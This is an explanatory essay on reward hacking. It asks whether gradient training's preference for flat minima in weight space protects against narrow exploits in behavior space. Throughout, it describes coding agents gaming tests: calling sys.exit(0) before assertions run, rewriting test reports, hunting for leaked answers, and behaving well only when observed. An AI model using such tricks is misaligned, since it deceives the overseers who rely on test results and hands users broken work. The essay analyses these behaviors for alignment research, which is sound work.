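# Sharp minima in parameter space and sharp optima in reward over behaviors

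## Background: weights, behaviors and two different landscapes

A neural network is at a flat optimum if small changes to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, leave its performance almost unchanged, and at a sharp optimum if small changes ruin it. A trick that earns very high reward without doing the job is narrow among the things a system can do, which is different from being narrow among the settings of its weights. Some people overlook this difference when they take comfort from the common claim that the usual training methods prefer flat optima, reasoning that a system trained this way should miss such tricks.

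### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The symbol θ stands for the whole list of them. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model used in an experiment below, has about 70 billion parameters. Once θ has a value, the network is one particular function from inputs to outputs.

Training scores θ with a loss, L(θ), a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix gives their usual loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, summed over a text and averaged over the training data. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

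Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. One step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the exact gradient would take a pass through all the training data, so in practice developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch. These estimates are correct on average, but each contains random error that makes the path through parameter space jitter. Implicit regularization is a preference among solutions that comes from the training algorithm itself, including this jitter, rather than from a penalty added to the loss. The supposed preference for flat minima is an example.

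### A coding agent and its expected return

For example, a language model can act as a coding agent that receives a programming task, writes and runs code, and gets a reward of 1 if the task's tests pass and 0 if they fail. A behavior, b, is what the agent does on the task from start to finish, including the program it submits. The agent's policy is the rule the network computes to give each possible action a probability in each situation.

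The policy therefore fixes a probability p_θ(b) for every behavior. For a piece of text this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. When the agent also runs commands and reads the results, the product includes the probabilities of the environment's replies, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for reinforcement learning in general. The expected return on a task is the average reward over all behaviors, each weighted by its probability:

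J(θ) = Σ p_θ(b) r(b)

Training averages this over many tasks. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, then subtracts a penalty discussed below.

Suppose the agent has only three possible behaviors, one of which is a program that quits before the tests can run and is therefore counted as a pass.

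| Behavior | Reward from tests | What the designers would give | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Program that quits early | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Faulty program | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Expected return is 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 before training and 0.95 afterwards, though the share of useful programs has fallen from 30% to 5%.

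To get from one column to the other, training climbs J where it would descend L. The gradient of J is

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(b) r(b) ∇log p_θ(b)

and since nobody can sum over every possible program, the algorithm samples a few behaviors and uses those. The version in Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first subtracts the average reward of the samples for the same prompt. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, and the update makes the passing attempts more probable. The reward of each sampled program enters this calculation. The slope of the reward from one program to its neighbors does not.

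### Proxy reward, true reward and exploits

The proxy reward is the signal used in training, such as whether tests pass, and the true reward is what the designers want, such as working software. Ackermann and colleagues use a separate expected return for each, because training can raise one while the other falls. An exploit is a behavior that scores high on the proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted, and learning one is reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that earn high reward.

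The program that quits early is a real exploit. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose test cases they had deliberately made wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. The model could still pass by calling sys.exit(0) before any test assertion ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In the runs that learned to hack, the hacking rate reached about 100% by the end. The setup made this easy, since the prompt hinted at these tricks and honest solutions earned no reward. The result shows that ordinary policy-gradient training can settle on such a behavior, but it is weaker evidence of how often training would find one without that help.

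Other exploits are more elaborate. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists objects that compare as equal to anything and a configuration file that rewrites the test report. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for it in the repository's history, in its raw storage or elsewhere on the disk. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments that did leak answers. Cheating rates on everyday tasks vary widely between current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages over 25 scenarios based on such tasks, reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Both entries are from November 2026.

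Proxy rewards for language models come mainly from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The model's score is used as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a known answer. Either kind of reward can be wrong about a particular behavior.

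Developers often try to limit the damage by keeping the new policy near the old one. The usual measure of how far apart two policies are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) log( P(b) / Q(b) )

The KL divergence is large when something is likely under P but rare under Q. With the table's "after" column as P and its "before" column as Q, it is about 3.8, nearly all of it from the early exit, whose probability rose ninetyfold. (Swapping the columns gives about 2.3, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense.) With a penalty of 0.2 times the KL subtracted from its expected return, the hacked policy scores about 0.18, which is worse than the 0.31 that the starting policy scores with no penalty. KL compares the probabilities of behaviors, so two weight settings can be far apart and still have a KL of zero if they make the same behaviors equally likely.

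### The weight landscape and the behavior landscape

The weight landscape has a point for every setting of a network's weights, and the height at each point is the loss or the expected return. It has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, so people only see slices of it. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted such slices for 27 standard reinforcement-learning environments. They took a trained policy network, picked two random directions in parameter space, shifted the weights slightly along each, and ran the agent for at least 200,000 time steps at every point to estimate its return. Simple control problems had broad peaks, while games with rare rewards had flat regions or noisy spikes. When they moved along the gradient instead of a random direction, they often found cliffs, where return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped.

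The behavior landscape has a point for every behavior, and the height is the reward. For the coding agent, each point is a program together with whatever the agent did to produce it. Correct solutions to a sorting problem occupy a fairly wide region of high reward, because the tests still pass if the agent renames the variables or swaps one sorting method for another. The early exit occupies a smaller region. An exit code of 0 conventionally signals success, so a grader that checks only the exit code records a pass. If the 0 is changed to a 1, the same program reports failure, and if the exit line comes after an assertion that fails, Python stops before reaching it. A narrow reward optimum is a high reward that only a small set of behaviors reaches, with much lower reward for nearby behaviors.

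The two landscapes differ in what "close by" means. Weights are lists of numbers, so the distance between two settings is ordinary geometric distance, though even that depends on how one scales the parameters. Programs and texts have no such standard distance. Counting changed characters puts sys.exit(0) next to sys.exit(1), while a measure based on what the code does puts them far apart. Ackermann and colleagues concede that a distance between language-model outputs is hard to define. Any claim that an exploit is narrow therefore depends on a choice of distance, even if that choice is unstated.

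The policy connects the two landscapes. Each point in the weight landscape fixes a distribution over behaviors, which we can picture as a cloud over the behavior landscape, thickest where behaviors are most probable. The height of that point, J, is the average height of the behavior landscape under the cloud. Training moves the cloud but doesn't change the behavior landscape, because the reward depends on the behavior and the tests stay the same when the weights change.

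Input smoothness is a third kind of smoothness, and it doesn't directly concern either landscape. It is how little a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. For example, an agent with this property gives nearly the same probabilities to the same programs when one word in its task is replaced by a synonym, but it can still quit early every time.

### Curvature and the Hessian

Parameter sharpness is how quickly the loss or the expected return changes when the parameters move slightly. At a minimum the slope is zero, so sharpness there depends on the second derivative, or curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. For example, if a network has a single weight w and the loss L(w) = ½aw², the minimum is at w = 0 and the curvature is a. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.01 when a = 2 and by 1 when a = 200.

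With many weights the curvature depends on the direction of the move. The Hessian, H, is the table of all the second derivatives; the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j grows. Near a minimum, a small step d raises the loss by about

½ dᵀHd

which is the many-dimensional form of ½aw². For any Hessian there is a set of perpendicular directions in which the curvatures separate cleanly. Those directions are its eigenvectors and the curvatures along them its eigenvalues. A loss with eigenvalues of 200 and 2 is a ravine, steep across and gentle along. Researchers often report the largest eigenvalue as the sharpness, or else the trace, which is the sum of all of them, and the two can rank the same pair of networks differently. For 70 billion parameters the full table would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so in practice they estimate these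 summaries without ever writing it down.

At a maximum of J, the curvatures are negative or zero, and the maximum is sharp if some of them are large in magnitude. Wang and colleagues show, in a simplified model of RLVR, that sampling noise during training shifts the expected value of their objective. To leading order, the shift depends on the Hessian of J multiplied by a matrix that describes the noise. Where J curves downward in every direction, noise lowers the expected value, and the same amount of noise lowers it more where the curvature is stronger.

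Flatness can also be defined without derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues call a maximum flat if no parameter change within a chosen radius lowers the expected reward by more than a chosen tolerance. For behaviors, they count sharp pairs, which are pairs of actions within a set distance of each other whose rewards differ by more than a set gap. Flatness depends on how parameter changes affect the reward averaged over behaviors, but two actions can form a sharp pair regardless of whether there is a network.

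### From one landscape to the other

Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes between direct and amortized optimizers. Direct optimizers search afresh for the best answer to each problem, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves, while amortized optimizers apply a mapping they have already learned. The paper classifies policies trained with policy gradients as amortized and predicts that advanced systems will combine both approaches.

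Whatever training favors in the weight landscape shapes an amortized optimizer's mapping, so a preference for flat regions could in principle affect which behaviors the system ends up with. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies flatness-seeking training to language models that learn from verifiable rewards, and Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the proxy reward. But the early exit is a narrow peak because of how the grader works, and a network that gives it a probability of 0.90 may or may not keep doing so when its weights change slightly. If training avoids sharp regions of the weight landscape, does it also avoid sharp peaks in the behavior landscape?

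## The argument that smooth training avoids narrow exploits

People who answer yes are relying on something like this argument:

1. SGD prefers flat solutions to sharp ones.
2. Catastrophic exploits, meaning exploits whose consequences the designers would badly regret, are sharp optima.
3. So SGD tends not to settle on catastrophic exploits.

This argument is a reconstruction. Many researchers assert the first premise and a few assert the second, but hardly anyone puts all three lines together. Ackermann and colleagues come closest, though their models trained without regularization still hacked the reward, and their remedy is an added penalty. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) calls the first premise a long-standing consensus but cites recent work in which SGD did not settle in the flattest regions available. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post that proposes a change to RLHF,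 starts from the second premise, that a model that has learned reward hacking probably earns far more reward than similar policies do.

### Two meanings of "sharp"

The argument is valid if "sharp" means the same thing in both premises. In the first, it describes a weight setting whose neighbors perform much worse. The second premise sounds right because changing one character of an exploit like the early exit eliminates the reward. But that makes the exploit narrow among behaviors, not among weight settings. With these two meanings, both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

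A toy example shows this. Suppose a coding agent has only two possible behaviors, sys.exit(0), which earns 1, and sys.exit(1), which earns 0. A single weight w sets the probability of the first:

J(w) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

This exploit is as narrow as possible in the behavior landscape, because its only neighbor earns nothing, but it lies on a plateau in the weight landscape. Lowering w from 6 to 5 reduces the expected return only from 0.998 to 0.993. Among the weights that earn a high return, the flattest make the exploit most certain, so a preference for flatness would entrench it here.

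A one-weight network proves that the inference can fail, but the inference may still hold for real networks if something links the two kinds of sharpness. At least three repairs to the argument use "sharpness" in a single sense throughout, and each needs a premise that the original version left unstated.

| Meaning of "sharp" | Premise 1 becomes | Premise 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| In parameters | Training prefers weight settings around which the return changes little | Networks that carry out exploits sit at weight settings around which the return changes a lot |
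| In inputs | Training prefers networks whose outputs change little when the situation changes slightly | Exploits need a network that responds abruptly to slight changes in the situation |
| In reward over behaviors | Training prefers behaviors whose neighbors also earn high reward | Exploits are behaviors whose neighbors earn much less |

### Sharp in parameters

This version keeps the first premise as researchers usually mean it. The argument then depends mainly on the second premise, which now says that a small change to a hacking network's weights would greatly reduce its return. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* calls this step "not obvious". The mapping from weights to action probabilities is so nonlinear that a peak in return over policies may have a quite different shape over weights.

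Part of the premise's appeal comes from the link between flatness and generalization, which is how well a network does on data that training left out. Quintin Pope, in a review of papers on SGD's biases, passes on one explanation of the link. Suppose the training data and the test data have separate minima that lie a short distance apart, with s as the shift between them. A network at the training minimum then has a test loss about

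½ sᵀHs

above the lowest it could reach nearby, so the same shift costs more where the curvature is stronger. One reader objected that the explanation only restates the question, because it doesn't tell us why the two minima should be close. A reply in the same discussion offers an intuition. In a flat basin, small changes to most weights hardly affect what the network does, so the surrounding region contains many slight variations on one behavior. Training and test data come from the same distribution, so one of those variations probably solves the test data as well.

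I find nothing wrong with this as an account of generalization, but

"Generalization" here means scoring about as well on new tasks as on training tasks, by the same measure. If that measure is a proxy reward, an agent that quits early on every unseen problem generalizes perfectly. Pope doesn't claim that flatness rules such agents out. He thinks the bottleneck in using one of the area's main mathematical tools is translating traits like deception and power-seeking into terms the tool can handle.

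Some authors replace flatness with simplicity. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) examines which minima are stable under SGD and finds that SGD favors solutions built on features that many training examples share over solutions that memorize the quirks of single examples. This bias would help against exploits that depend on such quirks, but the early exit is shared very widely. The same line passes every test suite that reads only the exit code, whereas honest solutions differ from problem to problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes finding that training has a bias, for instance towards small weights or smooth functions, from interpreting that bias as a preference for simplicity.

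The choice of algorithm also matters. Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, is the standard choice in much of deep learning. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with plain gradient descent on small two-layer networks trained to separate clusters of synthetic data. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. This result concerns simplicity in small networks, so it doesn't refute the first premise, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about SGD apply to every model.

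The second premise could even be backwards. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a network with two candidate solutions: u, which is simple but misaligned, and v, which is complex and does what the designers wanted. They use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. Each solution has a loss ℓ and a local learning coefficient λ, a measure of complexity that is lower for broader basins. After n training examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the log-odds in favor of u are

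[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] · n + [λ(v) − λ(u)] · log n

The intended solution v has the lower loss, so the first term favors it. This term grows faster than the second, so the formula favors v once there is enough data. Before that point, it can favor u for its broader basin, despite the higher loss. For example, if u's loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 10, the formula favors u up to about 117,000 examples.

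The formula describes a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that ideal statistical inference would give to different weight settings. SGD need not follow it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers in which SGD behaved much as the formula would suggest, first approaching a solution with a lower estimated λ and later converging to one with a higher λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the reasoning to reinforcement learning. In one of its training runs, the best policy was to seek a piece of cheese, but the agent had a different, simpler policy at an early checkpoint.

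In both works, the unwanted solution does worse on the training objective, which is why more data eventually disfavors it. An exploit, by contrast, does at least as well there as the intended solution. If the exploit also lies in the broader basin, both the objective and the breadth of the basin favor it, and no amount of data from the same flawed reward would reverse the result.

Saying that training "prefers" flat optima also leaves open how strong the preference is. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* recommends studying the bias in a landscape with many equally good minima that differ only in sharpness. That setup measures a preference among equally good solutions, but an exploit may earn much more than honest programs do. If honest programs pass 60% of the time and the early exit always passes, flatness would have to outweigh a difference of 0.4 in expected return. Training does sometimes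 make this kind of trade. Pope's review covers a paper in which gradient noise moved networks to flatter regions even though the training loss got worse. The optimist would need to know how much reward training gives up for a given gain in flatness.

### Sharp in inputs

This version of the argument best fits selective exploits. For example, a coding agent might write honest programs when a person will read the code but quit early when only the exit code counts, with the two cases differing by a single line in the task. The network would have to turn a small difference in its input into a complete change of behavior. Pope gives some reason to think that training works against this. He suspects that a bias towards low geometric complexity, roughly a preference for functions that vary little, is central to how networks learn general solutions, and that functions with sudden deviations from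 the pattern of the data go against this bias.

Many exploits don't have to be selective, contrary to the extra premise. An agent that quits early on every task needs no sensitivity to detail. So this version of the argument would at best cover strategies that depend on telling apart nearly identical situations, such as misbehaving only when nobody is checking. Those may be among the most dangerous strategies, but situations that matter differently to a designer often differ in many ways, which makes them easy for a smooth function to separate.

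Premise 1 is also doubtful here. *Adversarial examples*, inputs that look ordinary to people but that a network treats quite differently, show that standard training leaves networks with abrupt responses to some tiny changes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* presents these examples as a flaw hidden behind deep learning's apparent successes. Even a network whose probabilities vary smoothly can still switch suddenly if it always takes the more probable of two actions, because moving one action's probability from 0.499 to 0.501 changes its choice.

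### Sharp in reward over behaviors

On the third reading, premise 2 is close to what people mean when they call an exploit fragile. Premise 1 has the least support on this reading, because the policy gradient does not depend on how a behavior's neighbors would have scored.

Some people therefore propose changing the training so that it avoids narrow peaks. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* makes a token less likely when its estimated benefit is disproportionately large. A commenter on the post suggests a more principled version, which averages the reward for each behavior over many slight variations of it. Suppose 18 out of 20 variations of a correct program pass the tests, but only 2 out of 20 variations of the early exit do. The smoothed rewards are then 0.9 and 0.1, while the ordinary reward is 1 for both. This averaging makes premise 1 true by construction, at least for the variations included.

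When the reward comes from a reward model, ordinary training might supply the missing premise in another way. A reward model is a network that takes the policy's behaviors as inputs. If its own training made it smooth in those inputs, the policy would have few narrow peaks to find. Adversarial examples are evidence against this possibility too, and it doesn't apply to test suites because they aren't trained.

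Another commenter on the post questions the second premise and doubts that only undesired plans require precision. Landing a plane on an aircraft carrier requires great precision, and it is what the navy wants the pilot to do. Ejecting over the sea takes less precision but loses the plane. A training method that avoided narrow peaks would therefore also give up some wanted behaviors.

### Optimism that does not rest on flatness

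Beren Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortized optimizers described earlier, also expects some trained systems to avoid extreme strategies. He argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can arrive at behavior arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer can only extend a mapping it has learned, so its behavior in new situations will probably concentrate around its previous behavior. He also thinks an amortized optimizer is less likely to gain capabilities suddenly from little data, and concludes that such systems are likely much safer overall. His argument is easy to confuse with the one about flatness, but it does not rely on flat minima or curvature.

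Millidge argues that more computing power improves safety provided that the learned distribution gives little probability to unsafe outcomes, and that the main remaining risk is the system generalizing wrongly. He is highly uncertain about which kind of optimizer future systems will resemble, and allows that an amortized system might contain a direct optimizer that formed during training.

Millidge's argument depends on unsafe behavior being far from the behavior seen in training, which is different from being sharp. In reinforcement learning, past behavior includes everything that the policy tried and the reward reinforced. An agent that at first quits early 1% of the time may quit 90% of the time a few hundred updates later. The exploit is then its typical past behavior, so staying close to past behavior no longer protects against it. The argument is stronger for exploits that never came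 up in training.

The idea of a "loss function of reality" is a much broader kind of optimism that starts from a result about weight space. At a point where the slope is zero, the loss has a local minimum only if it curves upward in every direction. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, the point is a saddle, and there is still a way down. Under the simplifying assumption that each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, the probability that all of them curve up is 1 in 1,024 for ten weights, and it halves with every weight added. This fits the experience that large networks seldom get stuck at bad solutions. The idea's proponent extends the result to life in general, arguing that people too are mostly at saddle points, so there are no "rabbit holes" of the mind, and a change that hurts less is usually for the better.

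Extending the result from networks to human lives depends on an openly stated assumption that such metaphors carry over between domains. No one has shown that a human life is a descent on a surface with billions of independent directions. Even within machine learning, the result gives little reason to think that training avoids exploits. It concerns whether training gets stuck at a high loss, not whether the low-loss solutions are sharp or whether a low loss is what the designers wanted. If there is nearly always a way to improve the proxy, there may also be an easy downhill path from an honest policy to a hacking one.

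### The pessimist's premise

Pessimists start from the premise that strong optimization of a proxy finds extreme points, where the proxy and the goal diverge. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* quotes John Wentworth, who writes that proxies which at first seem roughly fine "will break down when lots of optimization pressure is applied".

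Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger formalized the idea in 2022. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return, and they show that this is rare. If the coding agent with three behaviors moves a probability of 0.1 from correct programs and 0.2 from faulty programs to the early exit, its expected proxy reward rises by 0.2 and its expected true reward falls by 0.1. Both returns are linear in how often the policy produces each behavior, so when all policies are allowed, some shift of this kind exists unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

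The theorem proves that a harmful improvement exists, but it doesn't show whether training finds it or how bad the extremes are. If a proxy's errors were unrelated to the goal and equally large everywhere, the behavior with the highest proxy reward would still probably be good. The pessimistic argument requires errors that grow towards the extremes, as they may for behaviors unlike any the designers considered.

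In the discussion of the post quoting Wentworth, two commenters disagree about what an agent would do with a flawed sense of value. Their example is an agent that has learned to value diamonds but would mistake certain fakes for them. One argues that the agent's planner will look for whatever scores highest, and so will find the fakes. The other replies that training rewarded the agent for thoughts that led to real diamonds, which gives it no particular reason to look for loopholes in its own judgment rather than do any of the many other things it could do.

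That reply, like Millidge's argument, depends on what training has reinforced. The reply helps if the reward was accurate on the behaviors that came up in training. In the early-exit case, the reward was wrong from the start, so training reinforces using the loophole and the agent doesn't need to search for it.

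## What gradient training penalizes

The claim that SGD prefers flat solutions rests on several results. Some researchers derive a penalty on steep slopes, others derive a limit on curvature, and they measure flatness in different ways. But all of their measures describe how the loss changes with the weights, not how the reward changes from one behavior to another.

### Measures of parameter sharpness

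In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks at flat minima generalize better. They defined a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error remains ..." (quoted in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, by Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). They reasoned that rounding the weights at a flat minimum increases the error only slightly, so the network can be described briefly, and minimum description length theory predicts that models with short descriptions generalize better.

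Researchers now usually reduce flatness to a single number. The table shows the common measures for two imaginary networks, each with 1,000 weights and at a minimum. Network A's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 of 0, while network B's eigenvalues are all 1. The length of a step d is written ‖d‖.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ_max | 100 | 1 |
| Trace | Σ λᵢ | 100 | 1,000 |
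| Frobenius norm | √(Σ λᵢ²) | 100 | 32 |
| Worst rise in loss within a ball of radius 0.1 | max of L(θ + d) − L(θ) for ‖d‖ ≤ 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Within a small radius ρ, the loss rises by at most about ½λ_max ρ², in the steepest direction. If every weight receives independent noise with variance s², the loss rises on average by about ½s² times the trace. So A is more fragile than B when someone picks the most harmful direction, but less fragile when noise affects all the weights equally.

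Batch size, the number of examples used for each gradient estimate, strongly affects sharpness. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six image and speech networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data. They then searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the rise was about 9% after small-batch training and 925% after large-batch training. Both versions classified 99.99% of the training images correctly, but accuracy on new images was 89.2% with small batches and 87.3% with large ones. Large batches did worse on new data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The sharp minima were steep along only about 5% of the dimensions.

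Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. They argue that the noisy gradients of small batches push the weights out of narrow basins, while the steadier gradients of large batches let them stay. The measurements fit this account but show only a correlation between sharpness and generalization, and batch size could affect each separately.

### The penalty on steep slopes

Gradient descent moves in finite steps, and this alone produces a form of implicit regularization. To see how, compare it with gradient flow, the smooth path that the weights would follow if every step were infinitely small. Let g be the gradient at the starting point. After a time η, gradient flow has reached about

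θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg

The last term appears because the slope changes along the way. A step of gradient descent keeps the initial slope throughout and lands at θ − ηg, so it differs from the flow by −(η²/2)Hg. Now, the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the sum of the squared slopes, is 2Hg. This means that gradient flow would make up the difference in the same time if it followed a slightly different loss:

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

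Barrett and Dherin derived this formula in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) and proved that gradient descent follows the modified loss more closely than the original one when the learning rate is moderate. For example, with L(w) = w², a starting point of w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent lands at 0.800. In the same time, gradient flow reaches 0.819 on the original loss and 0.803 on the modified loss.

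The penalty exists only relative to gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the difference would be zero if a full-batch step were compared with −η∇L instead.

At any minimum of the loss, every slope is zero, so the penalty is zero too, however sharp the minimum is. Barrett and Dherin state that the penalty doesn't help gradient descent escape from local minima. It does change the path gradient descent takes. At a small displacement d from a minimum, the penalty is (η/4)dᵀH²d, which grows with the square of the curvature, while the loss grows only in proportion to the curvature. Large networks tend to have connected valleys of equally good minima, and the penalty bends the path towards the flatter parts of a valley.

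In Barrett and Dherin's experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained with larger learning rates ended in flatter regions and classified test images more accurately. Test accuracy also improved when they added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This is evidence that the penalty itself helps, because a large learning rate has other effects that might have explained the first improvement.

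SGD adds a second penalty, which concerns disagreement between batches. Suppose one pass through the training data, called an epoch, consists of m batches, and Lₖ is the loss on batch k. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that SGD on average stays close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

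The new term measures how far the batch gradients spread around their average. At a minimum with one weight and two batches, the slopes might be +1 and −1. They average to zero, so the first penalty vanishes, but the second is η/4. If the slopes are +3 and −3, the second penalty is nine times as large. SGD can therefore favor one minimum over another even when the full gradient is zero at both. The exception is when the network fits every training example perfectly, because the batch gradients are then all zero. With small batches, the expected size of the penalties is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is consistent with Keskar and colleagues' finding that small batches lead to flatter minima.

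Smith and colleagues' formula describes the average over all batch orders, so a single run can deviate from it. It also requires the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch to be small, which they call an extreme approximation because an epoch usually has many batches. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) does a similar analysis for Adam, so the formulas above shouldn't be applied to Adam unchanged.

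Both penalties use only slopes with respect to the weights, so, like the policy gradient, they don't depend on how the reward differs between neighboring programs.

### The stability limit

A limit on curvature follows from an even simpler calculation. On the loss L(w) = ½aw², the slope at w is aw, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηa). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, and the weight jumps from side to side but approaches the minimum. With a curvature of 25 the factor is −1.5, and a displacement of 0.01 grows to 0.58 within ten steps. With many weights the same holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a minimum is stable only if

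η λ_max < 2

This condition applies at the minimum itself, unlike the gradient penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at any minimum where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 20.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that during full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. When they trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with practically infinitesimal steps, the largest eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With ordinary step sizes, it rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

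In one run, cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after training had reached the edge made the sharpness start rising at once, and it stopped only at the new limit. The learning rate sets a ceiling and the sharpness rises until it reaches it, so the flatness of these networks does not come from a general pull towards flat regions. There are exceptions to this rise. With cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use, sharpness typically drops at the end of training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) also finds that progressive sharpening happens only if the level at which sharpness would stabilize is above its initial level and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

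On an exact quadratic, the weights would diverge once the sharpness crossed the limit. Real losses also have cubic terms, so their curvature varies from place to place. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Damian and colleagues with proving that these terms create a feedback loop. When the weights oscillate by a distance x along the direction of greatest curvature, the oscillation adds about ½λ_max x² to the average loss. Lowering λ_max reduces this added loss, so gradient descent drifts towards lower curvature until the oscillation dies down.

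Noise from small batches tightens the limit. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, showed that if SGD with batch size B can stay near a minimum, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian there satisfies

‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) √(B/μ₀)

The number μ₀ measures how strongly the noise concentrates in steep directions, and it was about 1 in their convolutional image networks. For a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 64, the bound is 80, which allows at most sixteen directions as sharp as the full-batch limit of 20. Batches of 16 lower the bound to 40. The bound comes from how the noise behaves near a minimum with zero loss. At the minimum, every example's gradient is zero, so there is no noise. A small displacement raises the loss and creates noise in proportion to it, mostly in the steep directions, where movement raises the loss fastest. If the minimum is too sharp, the noise increases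 the displacement, which creates more noise, and SGD leaves exponentially fast.

Momentum, which mixes earlier updates into each new one, changes the sharpness limit. In the full-batch case, Cohen and colleagues derive a limit of (2 + 2β)/η for the most common kind of momentum, where β is the share of the previous update that carries over. With β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 38, compared with 20 without momentum. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that the largest eigenvalue of the full loss can be misleading with small batches, and uses batch sharpness instead. Batch sharpness, which is also a second derivative with respect to the weights, is the curvature of each batch's own loss along the direction of the update, averaged over batches.

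### One function with two sharpnesses

Parameter sharpness can differ between two networks that do exactly the same thing. Dinh and colleagues proved this for networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, and w₁ is positive. The loss is then ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. All of these pairs compute the same function, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The Hessian at a minimum is

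| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂² | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | w₁² |

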